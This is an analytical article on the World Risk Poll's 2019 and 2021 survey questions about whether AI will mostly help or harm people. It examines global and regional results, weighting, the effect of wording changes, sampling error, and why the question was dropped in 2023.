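# Global attitudes to AI in the World Risk Poll, 2019 to 2023

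## What did the World Risk Poll ask about AI, and in which years?

The World Risk Poll is an international survey of which risks people worry about, which harms they have suffered, and how well they think they could cope with a disaster. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, commissions it, and the polling company Gallup carries out the interviews every two years. In the first two rounds, in 2019 and 2021, interviewers asked people whether artificial intelligence would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The published question lists for 2023 and 2025 contain no such question, so the Poll's only two sets of answers to it predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

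### The survey and its four waves

The Poll is a module of a larger survey, the Gallup World Poll. Since 2005, Gallup has interviewed random, nationally representative samples for this survey in more than 150 countries, usually about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), interviewers visit people at home in most countries, but normally telephone them in Northern America, Western Europe, the Gulf states and the richer parts of Asia.

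The Lloyd's Register Foundation module has to fit into about ten minutes. Gallup tested a draft on 90 people in eight countries in December 2018, and it took 18 minutes on average. Some less-educated respondents also had trouble with the ideas of artificial intelligence, genetically modified food and self-driving vehicles. The Foundation still kept AI in the module because it wanted a first global measure of how people saw "emergent risks", as it explained in *Talking Risk* (2019).

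Four waves, or rounds of interviews, have followed.

| Wave | Interviews | Countries and territories | Questions on AI | Label on the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 154,195 | 142 | Help/harm question, in a list of three items | First report published in 2020 |
| 2021 | 125,911 | 121 | Help/harm question, after one on self-driving cars | World Risk Poll 2021 |
| 2023 | 146,910 | 142 | None in the published list | World Risk Poll 2024 |
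| 2025 | 143,459 | 140 | None in the published list | World Risk Poll 2026 |

The dip in 2021 happened because local pandemic restrictions kept Gallup out of some countries. According to the methodology published for that wave (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022), it covered about 94% of the world's population aged 15 and over. A wave's fieldwork can run past the year in its name. For example, Gallup surveyed Bangladesh for the 2021 wave in February and March 2022, well before ChatGPT's release.

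### How the Poll arrives at a global percentage

Headlines from the Poll usually quote a single world figure, which depends heavily on China and India. Gallup first weights the answers within each country to match the sample to the census on age, gender and, where good data exist, education or social status. It scales each country's weights to add up to its number of interviews. Pooling the answers at that stage would produce something close to a plain average of countries. China, with 3,500 interviews in 2021, would supply 2.8% of the total, and India, with 3,000, would supply 2.4%. Jamaica, with 505, would count for about a seventh as much as China.

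For global and regional figures Gallup therefore uses a second weight, the projection weight:

projection weight = national survey weight × (population aged 15 and over ÷ weighted sample size)

These weights add up, within each country, to the population aged 15 and over. In a country with a billion people of that age and 3,500 interviews, each respondent represents about 286,000 people on average. In a country with five million such people and 1,000 interviews, the average is 5,000. The global percentage is therefore the average of the national percentages, weighted by population.

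China and India each have roughly a fifth of the world's people aged 15 and over, so a ten-point change in either country moves the global figure by about two points. Their larger samples make the national estimates more precise but don't give either country more weight in the global figure. In 2021 the margin of error was 2.6 points in China and 2.0 in India, compared with roughly 3.5 to 5 in most other countries.

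When asked about AI in 2021, 39% of people worldwide answered "mostly help" and 28% "mostly harm", a net score (help minus harm) of 11 points. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) also splits the answers by experience of discrimination, but that breakdown leaves out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup could not ask about discrimination. In the remaining countries, 33% of people who had not experienced discrimination answered "mostly help" and 32% "mostly harm"; among those who had, 35% gave each answer. The two Gulf states are far too small to account for the gap between these results and the global net score, so nearly all of the world's net optimism in 2021 came from China.

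### The wording in 2019 and in 2021

In 2019 the poll asked respondents whether each of three things, including AI, would "mostly HELP" or "mostly HARM" people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), which collects the questions from all four waves, lists the three as genetically modified food, the use of nuclear power for electricity, and "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence".

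By 2021 the poll had dropped the food and nuclear items and asked about AI in a separate question. The interviewer first said that some machines or robots can now "think and make decisions on their own", and that people often call them artificial intelligence. The words "on their own" were new. The interviewer then asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence will mostly HELP or mostly HARM people", again referring to the respondent's country and the next 20 years.

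The preceding question was new too. It asked respondents to imagine that self-driving cars arrive within a few years, and to say whether they would feel safe riding in one without a human driver. Since 65% said no, most respondents in 2021 came to the help/harm question having just considered a machine they would not feel safe using.

The answer options were the same in both waves: mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion, neither, don't know, and refused. The last three are in brackets in the 2021 questionnaire, which normally means that the interviewer records these answers but does not read them out.

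In 2021, interviewers had a scripted reply for respondents who asked what "thinking machines" meant, but it did not define the term: "Please think about how you understand this issue." The question list shows no equivalent for 2019. Neither year's wording mentions software, search engines or voice assistants, so respondents might have been thinking of a factory robot, a phone or a film. The Foundation acknowledged in its 2021 report that people's understanding of AI may vary widely. The question therefore measures attitudes to whatever each respondent took AI to be.

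The Foundation's documents differ on where they place the sentence inviting people without an opinion to "please just say so". In the Foundation's question list, it is part of the scripted reply to people who asked what AI meant, so only they would hear it. The questionnaire printed at the back of the Foundation's 2021 report puts it at the end of the question itself, where everyone would hear it. The difference matters for the no-opinion share, the percentage who said they had no opinion or did not know, because people decline to answer more readily when an interviewer offers them the chance. The printed questionnaire seems the better guide because it reproduces the form with its answer codes, whereas the list is a summary that the Foundation compiled three years later. But interviewers may not have followed either version.

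### Whether the 2023 wave asked about AI

The 2023 list covers feelings of safety, the greatest source of risk in daily life, climate change, everyday hazards, injuries and safety training at work, household waste, resilience to disasters, and discrimination. The 2025 list drops the work and waste modules and covers extreme weather and disaster warnings in more detail. Neither list includes AI. The closest match is "Internet/technology related risks", a category Gallup could use for answers to the open question about the greatest risk in daily life. Answers naming AI would have been grouped there with answers naming online fraud.

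However, a note in the same document implies, if taken literally, that Gallup also asked the help/harm question in 2023. The note, beside the 2019 list of three items, gives the years in which the Poll repeated them as "2023, 2021" and adds "Only question about AI repeated for 2021 onwards".

Either the note is wrong or the 2023 list is incomplete. The second explanation is worth considering because another technology question has a similar mismatch. The 2021 item on whether people had used the internet in the past 30 days also has a note naming 2023 but is missing from the 2023 list. Perhaps the document omits a whole block on technology. But the internet item in the 2019 list has a note that names only 2021, so the notes contradict each other as well as the list. The notes are also incomplete, since the AI item in the 2021 list has none about other years, even though Gallup certainly asked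 about AI in 2019.

Evidence from outside the document favours the list:

- Gardner, Vaughan and Hey, in *The World Risk Poll*, a post by three members of the Foundation's staff, present the document as containing every question from every edition. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll* describes it in the same way, and puts AI among the subjects of "previous Polls", apart from those it gives for the 2024 and 2026 reports.
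- Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024) explains which earlier questions the researchers kept for 2023. It names the resilience questions and many of those behind *A Changed World?*, a report on risk during the pandemic. The help/harm question belonged to a different report from the 2021 wave, *A Digital World*, which the explanation does not mention.
- The Foundation published four reports from the 2023 interviews, on resilience, safety at work, waste, and people's worries and experiences of harm. None of them took AI as its subject.

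Descriptions of the public dataset suggest, but do not confirm, that the 2023 poll omitted the help/harm question about AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Data* offers the complete files for 2019 and 2021, but says the 2023 data would be released in stages, each alongside the report that used them. Princeton University's *World Risk Poll* describes the same arrangement. No 2023 report covered AI, so a variable on AI would have had no report to accompany. Neither page lists the variables, however, and searching the complete 2023 file for the question would provide better evidence than these descriptions.

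Two other sources are of little help in determining whether the 2023 Poll asked about AI. Our World in Data's *Mostly harm* (2023), a data series drawn from the Poll, runs from 2019 to 2021. It could not have included 2023 results because Our World in Data retrieved the figures in June 2023, before the Foundation had published anything from that year's interviews. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Gallup researchers Lau and Nugroho wrote that no standardised global data yet existed on how people think about AI, and that Gallup was now collecting some through its 2026 World Poll. This suggests that Gallup had no 2023 result, but it is weak evidence because their statement also leaves out the 2019 and 2021 results.

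The evidence makes it very likely that the 2023 wave had no AI question and that the note is an editing mistake. No published World Risk Poll figure on AI comes from 2023.

### Why the question disappeared

The Foundation has given no public reason for dropping it, but has published general rules for choosing questions. When it revised the questionnaire for 2021, it considered how well each question served its aims, whether the answers varied in interesting ways between countries or groups, how likely the answers were to change within two years, and how much space there was. While the 2023 survey was in the final stages of development, the Foundation used *The next Poll* to invite outsiders to suggest questions it could discontinue, or rest for one wave "because it is anticipated that change will be slow".

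The help/harm question would have fitted that description well, since the global answers had moved by only a point or two between 2019 and 2021. If slow change was the reason for leaving it out, the timing was unlucky, because Gallup conducted its 2023 interviews in the first year after ChatGPT's release. But this reason is an inference. The Foundation's appeal for suggestions did not mention AI, and a shortage of space would explain the omission equally well, since the 2023 module added sets of questions on waste and on safety training.

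### How a 2023 figure can appear by mistake

The Foundation has not dated its reports consistently. It published its AI findings in 2022 as the World Risk Poll 2021, after the year of the interviews. It named the next wave after the year of publication, so the "World Risk Poll 2024" uses interviews from 2023, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What the world worries about* (2024) makes clear. The Foundation's data page mixes the two systems, listing 427,016 interviews for the "2019, 2021, and 2024" reports. That total equals the sum of the 2019, 2021 and 2023 waves.

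Readers can easily mistake an old AI figure for a newer one. *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, 2024), an article for the Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy group published on 27 November 2024, opens by reporting that 42% of men and 35% of women worldwide believe AI will mostly benefit people over the next 20 years. It gives no year for these figures. Two paragraphs later, it introduces the World Risk Poll and describes the 2024 edition, which covered 142 countries. Anyone reading straight through would assume the percentages came from that edition, whose answers were collected in 2023.

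Roupakia's figures are the 2021 results. The 2021 report has the same 42% and 35%, and its figure of 33% for Southeast Asia as a whole is consistent with Roupakia's 36% for men and 30% for women there.

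## How did opinion change between 2019 and 2021?

Worldwide, opinion hardly changed. In the countries that Gallup surveyed in both years, the share of people who expected AI to mostly help fell from 40% to 39%, and the share who expected it to mostly harm fell from 30% to 28%, according to the 2021 report by Lloyd's Register Foundation. But opinion changed a great deal in some regions. People in Europe and Latin America became less worried, while Eastern Africa went from the second most hopeful region in the world to the most worried.

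The global net score was 10 points in 2019 and 11 in 2021. Because the Foundation rounds to whole percentages, the true change could be from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. The share of respondents who took neither side rose from 30% to 33%. Allowing for rounding, the true increase was between one and five points.

Restricting the comparison to countries surveyed in both years matters because the 2019 wave covered more countries. Across all 142 countries surveyed in 2019, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) gives 41% for "mostly help" and 30% for "mostly harm". Comparing that 41% with the 39% for 2021 doubles the apparent fall in optimism, because the two figures cover different sets of countries. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), an analysis of the 2019 answers for the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance,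 gives 40% for "mostly help" across the same 142 countries, presumably because of a small difference in weighting or rounding.

### Did more people have no opinion?

In 2021, 22% of respondents said they had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer, for a total of 30%. Another 2% said "neither". For 2019, the Foundation published only a single figure for all of these answers, 29% across the 142 countries.

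The share of people with no opinion probably rose by two or three percentage points. If "neither" was as rare an answer in 2019 as in 2021, the share in countries polled in both years rose from about 28% to 30% or 31%. It could have stayed level only if almost nobody answered "neither" in 2019.

Neudert and colleagues split the 2019 answers further, but their categories don't match those for 2021. Their regional table has columns for "neither" and "do not know", but none for "no opinion". Each row adds up to about 100%, so people with no opinion must be in one of those two columns. They are probably in "neither", which ranges from 12% to 21% across the regions, compared with 2% worldwide in 2021. Comparing the "neither" figures directly would therefore wrongly suggest that this answer had almost disappeared by 2021.

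The "do not know" column is more useful. It shows 18% for East Asia and 19% for South Asia, which together have about half of the world's people aged 15 and over. Those two regions alone therefore contributed about nine points to the global figure for 2019, more than the 8% who did not know or refused in 2021. So "don't know" became less common while "no opinion" became more common, and adding the two together is safer than following either separately. Our World in Data (2023) has a combined series for both years, which covers the Foundation's regions and groups by sex, age, education, income and employment, but not the world as a whole.

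### Who was undecided in 2021?

Women were seven percentage points less likely than men to answer "mostly help", largely because more of them had no opinion or did not know (33% against 28%, including refusals). The difference on "mostly harm" was smaller, at 29% of women and 27% of men. The gender gap in having no opinion can be much wider within a country. In Denmark, 32% of women and 20% of men had no opinion, before adding those who did not know, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation country sheet.

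Answers in 2019 followed a similar pattern by age. Among women, 42% of those aged 15 to 29 answered "mostly help", compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over. Among men, the figures were 47% and 40%. The share answering "mostly harm" was 30% or 31% among women of every age, and was lower among the oldest men (25%) than among the youngest (30%). Older people were therefore no more likely than younger people to expect harm, but they were more likely to give neither answer.

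Internet access made a larger difference in 2021:

| | Mostly help | Mostly harm | No opinion | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has internet access | 44% | 26% | 22% | 5% |
| No internet access | 28% | 32% | 23% | 15% |

Nearly all of the extra uncertainty among people without internet access came from "don't know" answers rather than "no opinion", which is consistent with many of them never having heard of AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that using voice assistants on a phone may make people more comfortable with AI in general. It found that people with internet access were more optimistic even when compared with people of similar education. Among people with primary schooling or less, 34% overall answered "mostly help", compared with 43% of those who had internet access.

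But the two groups differ in more than education. In 2021, the share of people who had used the internet in the past month ranged from 27% in Central and Western Africa to 93% in Northern America, so comparing people with and without access is partly comparing countries. The trend over time doesn't support the Foundation's suggestion either. Internet use in the common countries rose from 54% to 63% between the waves. If going online moved people from the second row of the table to the first, that rise alone should have added one to two points to "mostly help" and taken about a point off the no-opinion share, but "mostly help" fell and the no-opinion share rose.

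People who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were also more likely to give an opinion. Of them, 27% had no opinion or did not know, compared with 32% of other people.

### Opposite movements in different regions

The table uses the Foundation's fifteen regions for both years, in order of how far the net score moved. Neudert and colleagues use only nine regions, with all of Europe in one and a single figure for Africa. Seven regions are the same in both sets, and for these, Neudert and colleagues give percentages identical to those in the Foundation's own report on 2019. "Other" covers everyone who answered neither "mostly help" nor "mostly harm".

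| Region or country | Mostly help, 2019 → 2021 (%) | Mostly harm, 2019 → 2021 (%) | Net score, 2019 → 2021 | Change in net score | Other, 2019 → 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 37 → 44 | 51 → 35 | −14 → +9 | +23 | 12 → 21 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 → 30 | 49 → 34 | −23 → −4 | +19 | 25 → 36 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 40 → 43 | 42 → 26 | −2 → +17 | +19 | 18 → 31 |
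| Northern/Western Europe | 44 → 48 | 41 → 27 | +3 → +21 | +18 | 15 → 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 34 → 38 | 40 → 27 | −6 → +11 | +17 | 26 → 35 |
| Northern America | 41 → 33 | 47 → 34 | −6 → −1 | +5 | 12 → 33 |
| Central Asia | 36 → 33 | 34 → 28 | +2 → +5 | +3 | 30 → 39 |
| Northern Africa | 25 → 23 | 36 → 33 | −11 → −10 | +1 | 39 → 44 |
| Southern Asia | 31 → 31 | 33 → 36 | −2 → −5 | −3 | 36 → 33 |
| Eastern Asia | 59 → 57 | 11 → 13 | +48 → +44 | −4 | 30 → 30 |
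| Middle East | 38 → 32 | 33 → 32 | +5 → 0 | −5 | 29 → 36 |
| Southeastern Asia | 37 → 33 | 25 → 27 | +12 → +6 | −6 | 38 → 40 |
| Central/Western Africa | 35 → 30 | 32 → 37 | +3 → −7 | −10 | 33 → 33 |
| Southern Africa | 43 → 24 | 37 → 37 | +6 → −13 | −19 | 20 → 39 |
| Eastern Africa | 45 → 22 | 30 → 51 | +15 → −29 | −44 | 25 → 27 |
| China | 59 → 56 | 9 → 13 | +50 → +43 | −7 | 32 → 31 |
| United States | not published → 32 | not published → 34 | not published → −2 | unknown | not published → 34 |

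Regional scores moved in opposite directions, although the global figure stayed steady. The net score rose by 17 points or more in all three European regions, Latin America, and Australia and New Zealand. It fell by 10 or more in every African region except the north. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Scores in the two most populous regions, Eastern and Southern Asia, changed by only a few points, which also helped keep the global figure steady.

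The improvement in Europe, Latin America and Australasia came much more from falling worry than from rising hope. In those five regions, the share of people answering "mostly harm" fell by 13 to 16 points, while the share answering "mostly help" rose by only 3 to 7. The rest of the change was an increase in undecided answers. Northern America was the most extreme case. Hope and worry both fell there, and the share of people who took neither side rose from 12% to 33%. Americans and Canadians had not warmed to AI by 2021, even though their net score rose.

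In Eastern Africa, the undecided share barely changed, while the share answering "mostly help" halved and the share answering "mostly harm" rose by 21 points. It was the only region in 2021 where more than half of people expected harm. In Southern Africa, "mostly harm" stayed at 37%, but "mostly help" fell by 19 points and the undecided share rose by the same amount.

A map description on the Lloyd's Register Foundation web page *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* wrongly lists Eastern Africa among the most optimistic regions, with a figure of "4.4%". That figure is the ratio of "mostly help" to "mostly harm" answers in Eastern Asia, 4.4 to 1.

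The African results also changed the comparison between rich and poor countries. In 2019, the Foundation saw no clear link between a country's wealth and its people's optimism about AI, since 45% of people in low-income economies and 44% in high-income economies answered "mostly help". But its 2021 chapter on AI is subtitled "People in low-income regions most wary of potential harms".

Unlike the global comparison, these regional figures aren't limited to the 119 countries and territories that Gallup surveyed in both waves. The 2019 figures include 23 others, and the 2021 figures include two others. The 2019 world total for "mostly help" is 40% or 41% with or without the 23, but leaving them out could change a single region's figure a lot. A swing of 44 points is too big to dismiss on this ground alone, but some of it may come from the change in which countries Gallup surveyed.

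### Changes in individual countries

China is the only country whose figures for both 2019 and 2021 are discussed in the reports by the Foundation and the Oxford group. Its net score fell from 50 points to 43 as "mostly harm" rose from 9% to 13%, though China remained far more optimistic than most of the world. Neither organisation ranked countries by how much their answers changed, but anyone could calculate a ranking from the public dataset that Princeton University lists.

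Other countries have to be compared with their region's 2019 figures. The Foundation's Northern America region consists of the United States and Canada, and about nine-tenths of its people are American, so the US figures for 2019 must have been close to the regional 41% and 47%. By 2021 the US figures were 32% and 34%. In Eastern Africa, 62% of people in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda answered "mostly harm" in 2021, around twice the regional average in 2019. Some of the largest national rises in worry were therefore probably in Eastern Africa.

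Some of the largest falls were probably in Europe. Neudert and colleagues found in 2019 that more than half of Belgians expected AI to mostly harm people, and that worry was also high in Spain, Portugal and Greece. Two years later, seven of the ten countries with the highest net scores were European:

- South Korea (55 points) and Japan (49) came first and second, and China (43) was fifth.
- Finland (48) and Sweden (44) came between Japan and China.
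- Germany (39), Norway (38), Estonia (37), Denmark (36) and Iceland (34) filled the remaining places.

In its summary of these results, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* notes that views were more positive in places that lead in developing AI, and suggests that familiarity builds confidence. The United States is an exception, because it is a leading developer of AI but its people were evenly divided. Familiarity does not explain the European figures very well either. Northern and Western Europe had a net score of only 3 points in 2019, and it seems unlikely that the region became so much more familiar with AI by 2021.

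### Occupation, religion and discrimination

For some groups, the published results cover only one of the two waves. The breakdown by occupation is from 2019, when Neudert and colleagues found that business executives and government officials were the most hopeful, with 47% answering "mostly help" and 36% "mostly harm". Professionals such as doctors and teachers came next (44% and 39%). More construction and manufacturing workers answered "mostly harm" than "mostly help" (42% and 35%), as did service workers such as drivers and maids (41% and 35%). Neudert and colleagues link these results to the long history of automation in manufacturing and services, but the question did not mention jobs, so the link is a guess. Farmers and fishermen were the least likely to answer "mostly harm" (28%), but 17% of them did not know, compared with 3% of professionals.

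The same paper concludes that public agencies in many countries will struggle to persuade citizens that machine learning is worth adopting. This goes well beyond the evidence, since Gallup asked about "machines or robots", not about their use by governments. The paper also says that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see AI as beneficial, but its table shows that 31% of respondents in South Asia answered "mostly help" and 33% "mostly harm".

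In 2021, people who called religion important in their daily lives were less hopeful about AI than everyone else: 32% answered "mostly help" and 34% "mostly harm", compared with 48% and 21% among the rest. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that the gap persisted among people with both internet access and post-secondary education, where 47% of the religious and 64% of the rest were hopeful.

That check doesn't account for nationality. Only 17% of people in Eastern Asia called religion important, so the non-religious group includes many Chinese respondents, who were optimistic about AI, whatever the reason. Comparisons within one country are better evidence because they don't mix nationalities. The Foundation gives one for the United States, where 25% of religious people and 43% of others answered "mostly help".

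The global split on discrimination was even, but in 16 countries the share expecting harm was at least ten points higher among people who had experienced discrimination. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* gives the figures for three of the most optimistic countries: 26% against 14% in Norway, 26% against 15% in Denmark, and 21% against 11% in Sweden. The page describes discrimination as increasing the "mostly harm" answers, but a single survey can establish only a correlation.

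The Foundation's report on the 2019 wave does not break down the AI answers by religion or by discrimination, so there is no published trend for either.

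## How far can the 2019 and 2021 results be compared?

In some regions, the answers changed by far more than chance would explain, but it is harder to say whether opinion changed as much. In 2021 Gallup asked a slightly different question, at a different point in the interview, in fewer countries, and often by telephone instead of face to face. Small changes, including the one-point fall in global optimism, are not evidence that opinion changed or that it stayed the same.

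### How much of the change could be chance?

Gallup interviews a fresh sample of people in each wave, so two waves would differ a little even if nobody had changed their mind. The usual measure of this is the margin of error, the range within which about 95 in 100 repeated surveys would fall. For a simple random sample, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) gives the formula in its methodology for the first wave:

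margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 50% of respondents give a particular answer (p) and there are the usual 1,000 interviews (n), the margin of error is 3.1 points. The difference between two such waves includes the sampling error of both, so its margin is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or 4.4 points.

Real samples are less precise than this. Some respondents count for more than others after weighting, and in face-to-face surveys interviewers complete eight or ten interviews in the same small area, where neighbours tend to think alike. The design effect expresses the loss of precision. It is the variance of an estimate from the real sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For clustering, the formula is:

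design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

Here c is the number of interviews in each cluster, and ρ measures how similar the answers within a cluster are. The Foundation's illustration uses 10 interviews and a ρ of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9. Margins grow with the square root of the design effect, so a margin of 4.4 points becomes about 6. The true ρ for the AI question could be higher or lower. The Foundation's published margins for each country allow for weighting but not for clustering, so they are too narrow wherever Gallup interviewed face to face.

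In China, the share answering "mostly help" fell from 59% in 2019 to 56% in 2021, on samples of 3,709 and 3,500. Using the published design effects, and 1.9 for clustering in 2019, the margin of error on that change is about 3.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. The rise in "mostly harm" from 9% to 13% probably isn't due to chance, because its margin of error is only about 2.3 points. This margin is smaller because the percentages are closer to zero.

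The United States had a much larger change. If its 2019 figure was close to the regional 47%, the share answering "mostly harm" fell by about 13 points. Gallup interviewed Americans by telephone in both waves, so the samples were not clustered. The published margins of error, 3.9 and 3.8 points, give a margin of about 5.4 points for the change, so a 13-point fall is too large to be due to chance.

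Net scores need more caution than single percentages. If 40% of people answer "mostly help" and 30% "mostly harm" in both waves, the margin of error on a change in the net score is about 7 points with simple random samples of 1,000, and about 10 with a design effect of 1.9. Sampling error in China and India alone gives any change in the global figure a margin of nearly a point, before adding clustering or error from the other 117 countries, so a fall from 40% to 39% is indistinguishable from no change.

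### Did the new wording and order affect the answers?

The words added in 2021, "on their own", emphasise that no human is in control, which would probably make people more likely to answer "mostly harm". The size of this effect may vary between languages, since Gallup's partners translated the questionnaire into more than 100 of them.

The questions that came before the one on AI could have mattered more. In the 2019 list, someone who had just called nuclear power harmful might go on to call AI harmful too, or might find AI mild by comparison. In 2021, respondents had just been asked about riding in a driverless car. Three questions about whether they worried about the theft or misuse of their personal data online came before that, in the order Lloyd's Register Foundation lists them. Both topics seem more likely to raise worry about AI than to calm it.

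On balance, the changes should have made people sound more worried in 2021, but "mostly harm" fell slightly worldwide and steeply in Europe. Perhaps the effects were small, the 2019 list had raised worry even more, or the real fall in worry was larger than the figures suggest. Gallup could have tested these possibilities with a split-sample experiment, giving each version to a random half of respondents. In its 2021 methodology, Lloyd's Register Foundation discusses trends without mentioning such an experiment. It warns about the changes in countries and survey mode, but not about those in wording or order.

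The Poll's early tests don't fill the gap. Before the 2019 wave, Gallup held cognitive interviews with 90 adults in eight countries, talking at length about how they understood draft questions. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, three of the draft questions mentioned AI: how much people knew about it, how harmful it could be to people in their country, and how harmful it could be to them personally. None offered "help" as an answer, and people who knew nothing about AI were supposed to skip the question about their country. The published help/harm question has no such filter.

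Answers in those interviews may show an order effect. Right after the three questions, interviewers asked people to name the greatest threat to their personal safety. Some named artificial intelligence, and some a very bad storm, both of which they had just heard in a list. Earlier in the interview, when asked about the biggest sources of harm in the country, people had given answers such as car accidents, alcoholism, unemployment and corruption. This is weak evidence because the two questions differ and the sample was tiny.

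Northern America provides better evidence that the question itself affected the answers. The share taking neither side rose there from 12% to 33%, and in Australia and New Zealand from 18% to 31%. Gallup surveyed the same four countries by telephone in both waves, so neither coverage nor survey mode explains the increases. A clearer invitation to say "no opinion" in 2021 seems a more likely explanation than a fifth of Americans and Canadians losing their opinion of AI in two years, though the Foundation's documents are inconsistent about whether everyone heard that invitation.

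Leaving out the undecided gives a rough correction, provided that inviting undecided answers draws people equally from both sides. Among those who chose a side, the share answering "mostly help" barely changed in Northern America between 2019 and 2021, from 47% to 49%. It rose from 52% to 64% in Northern and Western Europe and from 49% to 62% in Australia and New Zealand, but fell from 60% to 30% in Eastern Africa. The European and African changes remain after this correction, while the apparent improvement in Northern America nearly disappears.

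### Which countries did the pandemic affect?

Between 2019 and 2021, Gallup dropped 23 countries and territories and added two, the Czech Republic and Iceland. Lloyd's Register Foundation says 36 countries switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews, but its country tables for the two waves show 37. The response rates below are regional medians.

| Region | In the 2019 wave only | Moved to telephone by 2021 | Response rate, 2019 → 2021 |
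|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | Montenegro | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Greece, North Macedonia, Serbia | 34% → 8.5% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Guatemala | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Venezuela | 38% → 28.5% |
| Australia and New Zealand | None | None | 9% → 6.5% |
| Northern/Western Europe | Luxembourg | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 7% → 4% |
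| Eastern Europe | Belarus | Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Russia, Slovakia, Ukraine | 47% → 7% |
| Northern America | None | None | 6% → 6% |
| Central Asia | Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan | None | 63% → 61.5% |
| Northern Africa | Libya | Algeria, Morocco | 36% → 31% |
| Southern Asia | None | Sri Lanka | 64% → 68% |
| Eastern Asia | None | China | 14% → 5.5% |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Kuwait, Palestinian Territories, Yemen | Jordan, Lebanon, Turkey | 45% → 30% |
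| Southeastern Asia | None | Malaysia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam | 48% → 15% |
| Central/Western Africa | Chad, Gambia, Liberia, Mauritania, Niger | Gabon | 80% → 69% |
| Southern Africa | Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho | None | 79% → 86% |
| Eastern Africa | Ethiopia, Madagascar, Malawi, Rwanda | None | 79% → 67% |

A telephone survey misses people without a phone (under-coverage). Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that the groups most affected differ from country to country. These groups are probably poorer and less likely to be online than average, and people without internet access were less hopeful about AI. Moving to the telephone should therefore have made a country look more optimistic. Gallup's weighting cannot correct for every difference between people with and without phones. People may also answer differently by phone than in person at home, which the Foundation's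 discussion does not mention.

The change in survey mode doesn't explain the overall pattern. Net scores rose by 17 points in Eastern Europe and 19 in Latin America, where most people lived in countries that had switched to telephone interviews. But they also rose by 19 points in Australia and New Zealand, where neither country had switched, and by 18 in Northern and Western Europe, where only the three small Baltic countries had. Net scores fell in Eastern and Southern Africa, where the survey mode hadn't changed.

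Coverage is a more serious concern in Eastern Africa, because the four countries missing in 2021 include Ethiopia, the most populous in the region. Together they have roughly 45% of the region's people aged 15 and over. If opinion in the other seven countries had not changed, 51% of people there would already have expected harm in 2019. The regional figure that year was 30%, so only about 4% of people in the four missing countries could have expected harm, which is lower than even the 9% in China. Ethiopia's absence may explain some of the rise in worry, but most of it must have happened in the countries polled in both years.

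In China, both the interview method and the area covered changed between 2019 and 2021. Gallup interviewed people at home in 2019, by mobile phone in 2021 and through a web panel in 2023. The 2019 sample left out Xinjiang and Tibet, about 5% of the population, while the 2021 sample left out only Tibet. If telephone interviews favour optimists, Chinese optimism fell by more than the results show.

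Gallup also changed its weighting everywhere. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, from 2020 Gallup adjusted telephone samples for the relative numbers of landlines and mobile phones. From 2021 it adjusted face-to-face samples for unequal chances of selecting each area and household. These changes should make the later figures more accurate but somewhat less comparable with those from 2019. The Foundation has not published the 2019 AI answers with the new weights, so the effect on the trend is unknown.

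### Should wider internet use have raised optimism?

The rise in internet use, from 54% to 63%, should have lifted optimism if new users had taken on the views of people already online. With the 16-point gap in "mostly help" between people with and without access, the expected rise is:

0.09 × 16 points = 1.4 points

The share answering "mostly help" fell by a point, leaving it roughly two and a half points below the level expected from the growth in internet users alone. Taken at face value, this means that optimism fell slightly among people with similar internet access, and that the growth in users made the overall fall smaller.

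This should not be taken at face value, because the 54% and 63% refer to people who had used the internet in the past 30 days, while the 16-point gap is between people with and without access. If 44% of people with access and 28% of those without average out to the global 39%, about 69% of people must have had access in 2021, somewhat more than the 63% who had recently been online. Access may also have grown faster or slower than use.

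New internet users are also unlikely to have the same views on AI as established ones. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that internet use rose by 18 points among people aged 65 and over, but by only six among those under 50, and older people were less hopeful about AI in 2019. The 16-point gap also partly reflects differences between countries. The true effect of the extra users could therefore be well below 1.4 points.

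The growth in internet use may be partly due to the switch to telephone interviews. Use among older people rose most in Eastern Europe, Southeastern Asia, Eastern Asia and Latin America, all regions where many interviews had moved to the phone. Much of the growth was probably real, since the Foundation cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, that 782 million people came online over the same period. A sample with more internet users should contain more optimists, whether those users were new to the internet or only easier to reach by phone. It is therefore slightly puzzling that optimism did not rise, but the three added words or the question about driverless cars could explain this without any change of opinion.

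### What did people think they were being asked about?

A trend is meaningful only if people understood the question in much the same way both times. When Lloyd's Register Foundation published the 2021 results, it defined AI as software that simulates human cognition and perception, with voice assistants, medical diagnosis, teaching tools and climate models as examples. Respondents heard only a phrase about thinking "machines or robots", without this definition or the examples. That phrase might have made them think of a machine that takes people's jobs or something that doesn't exist yet.

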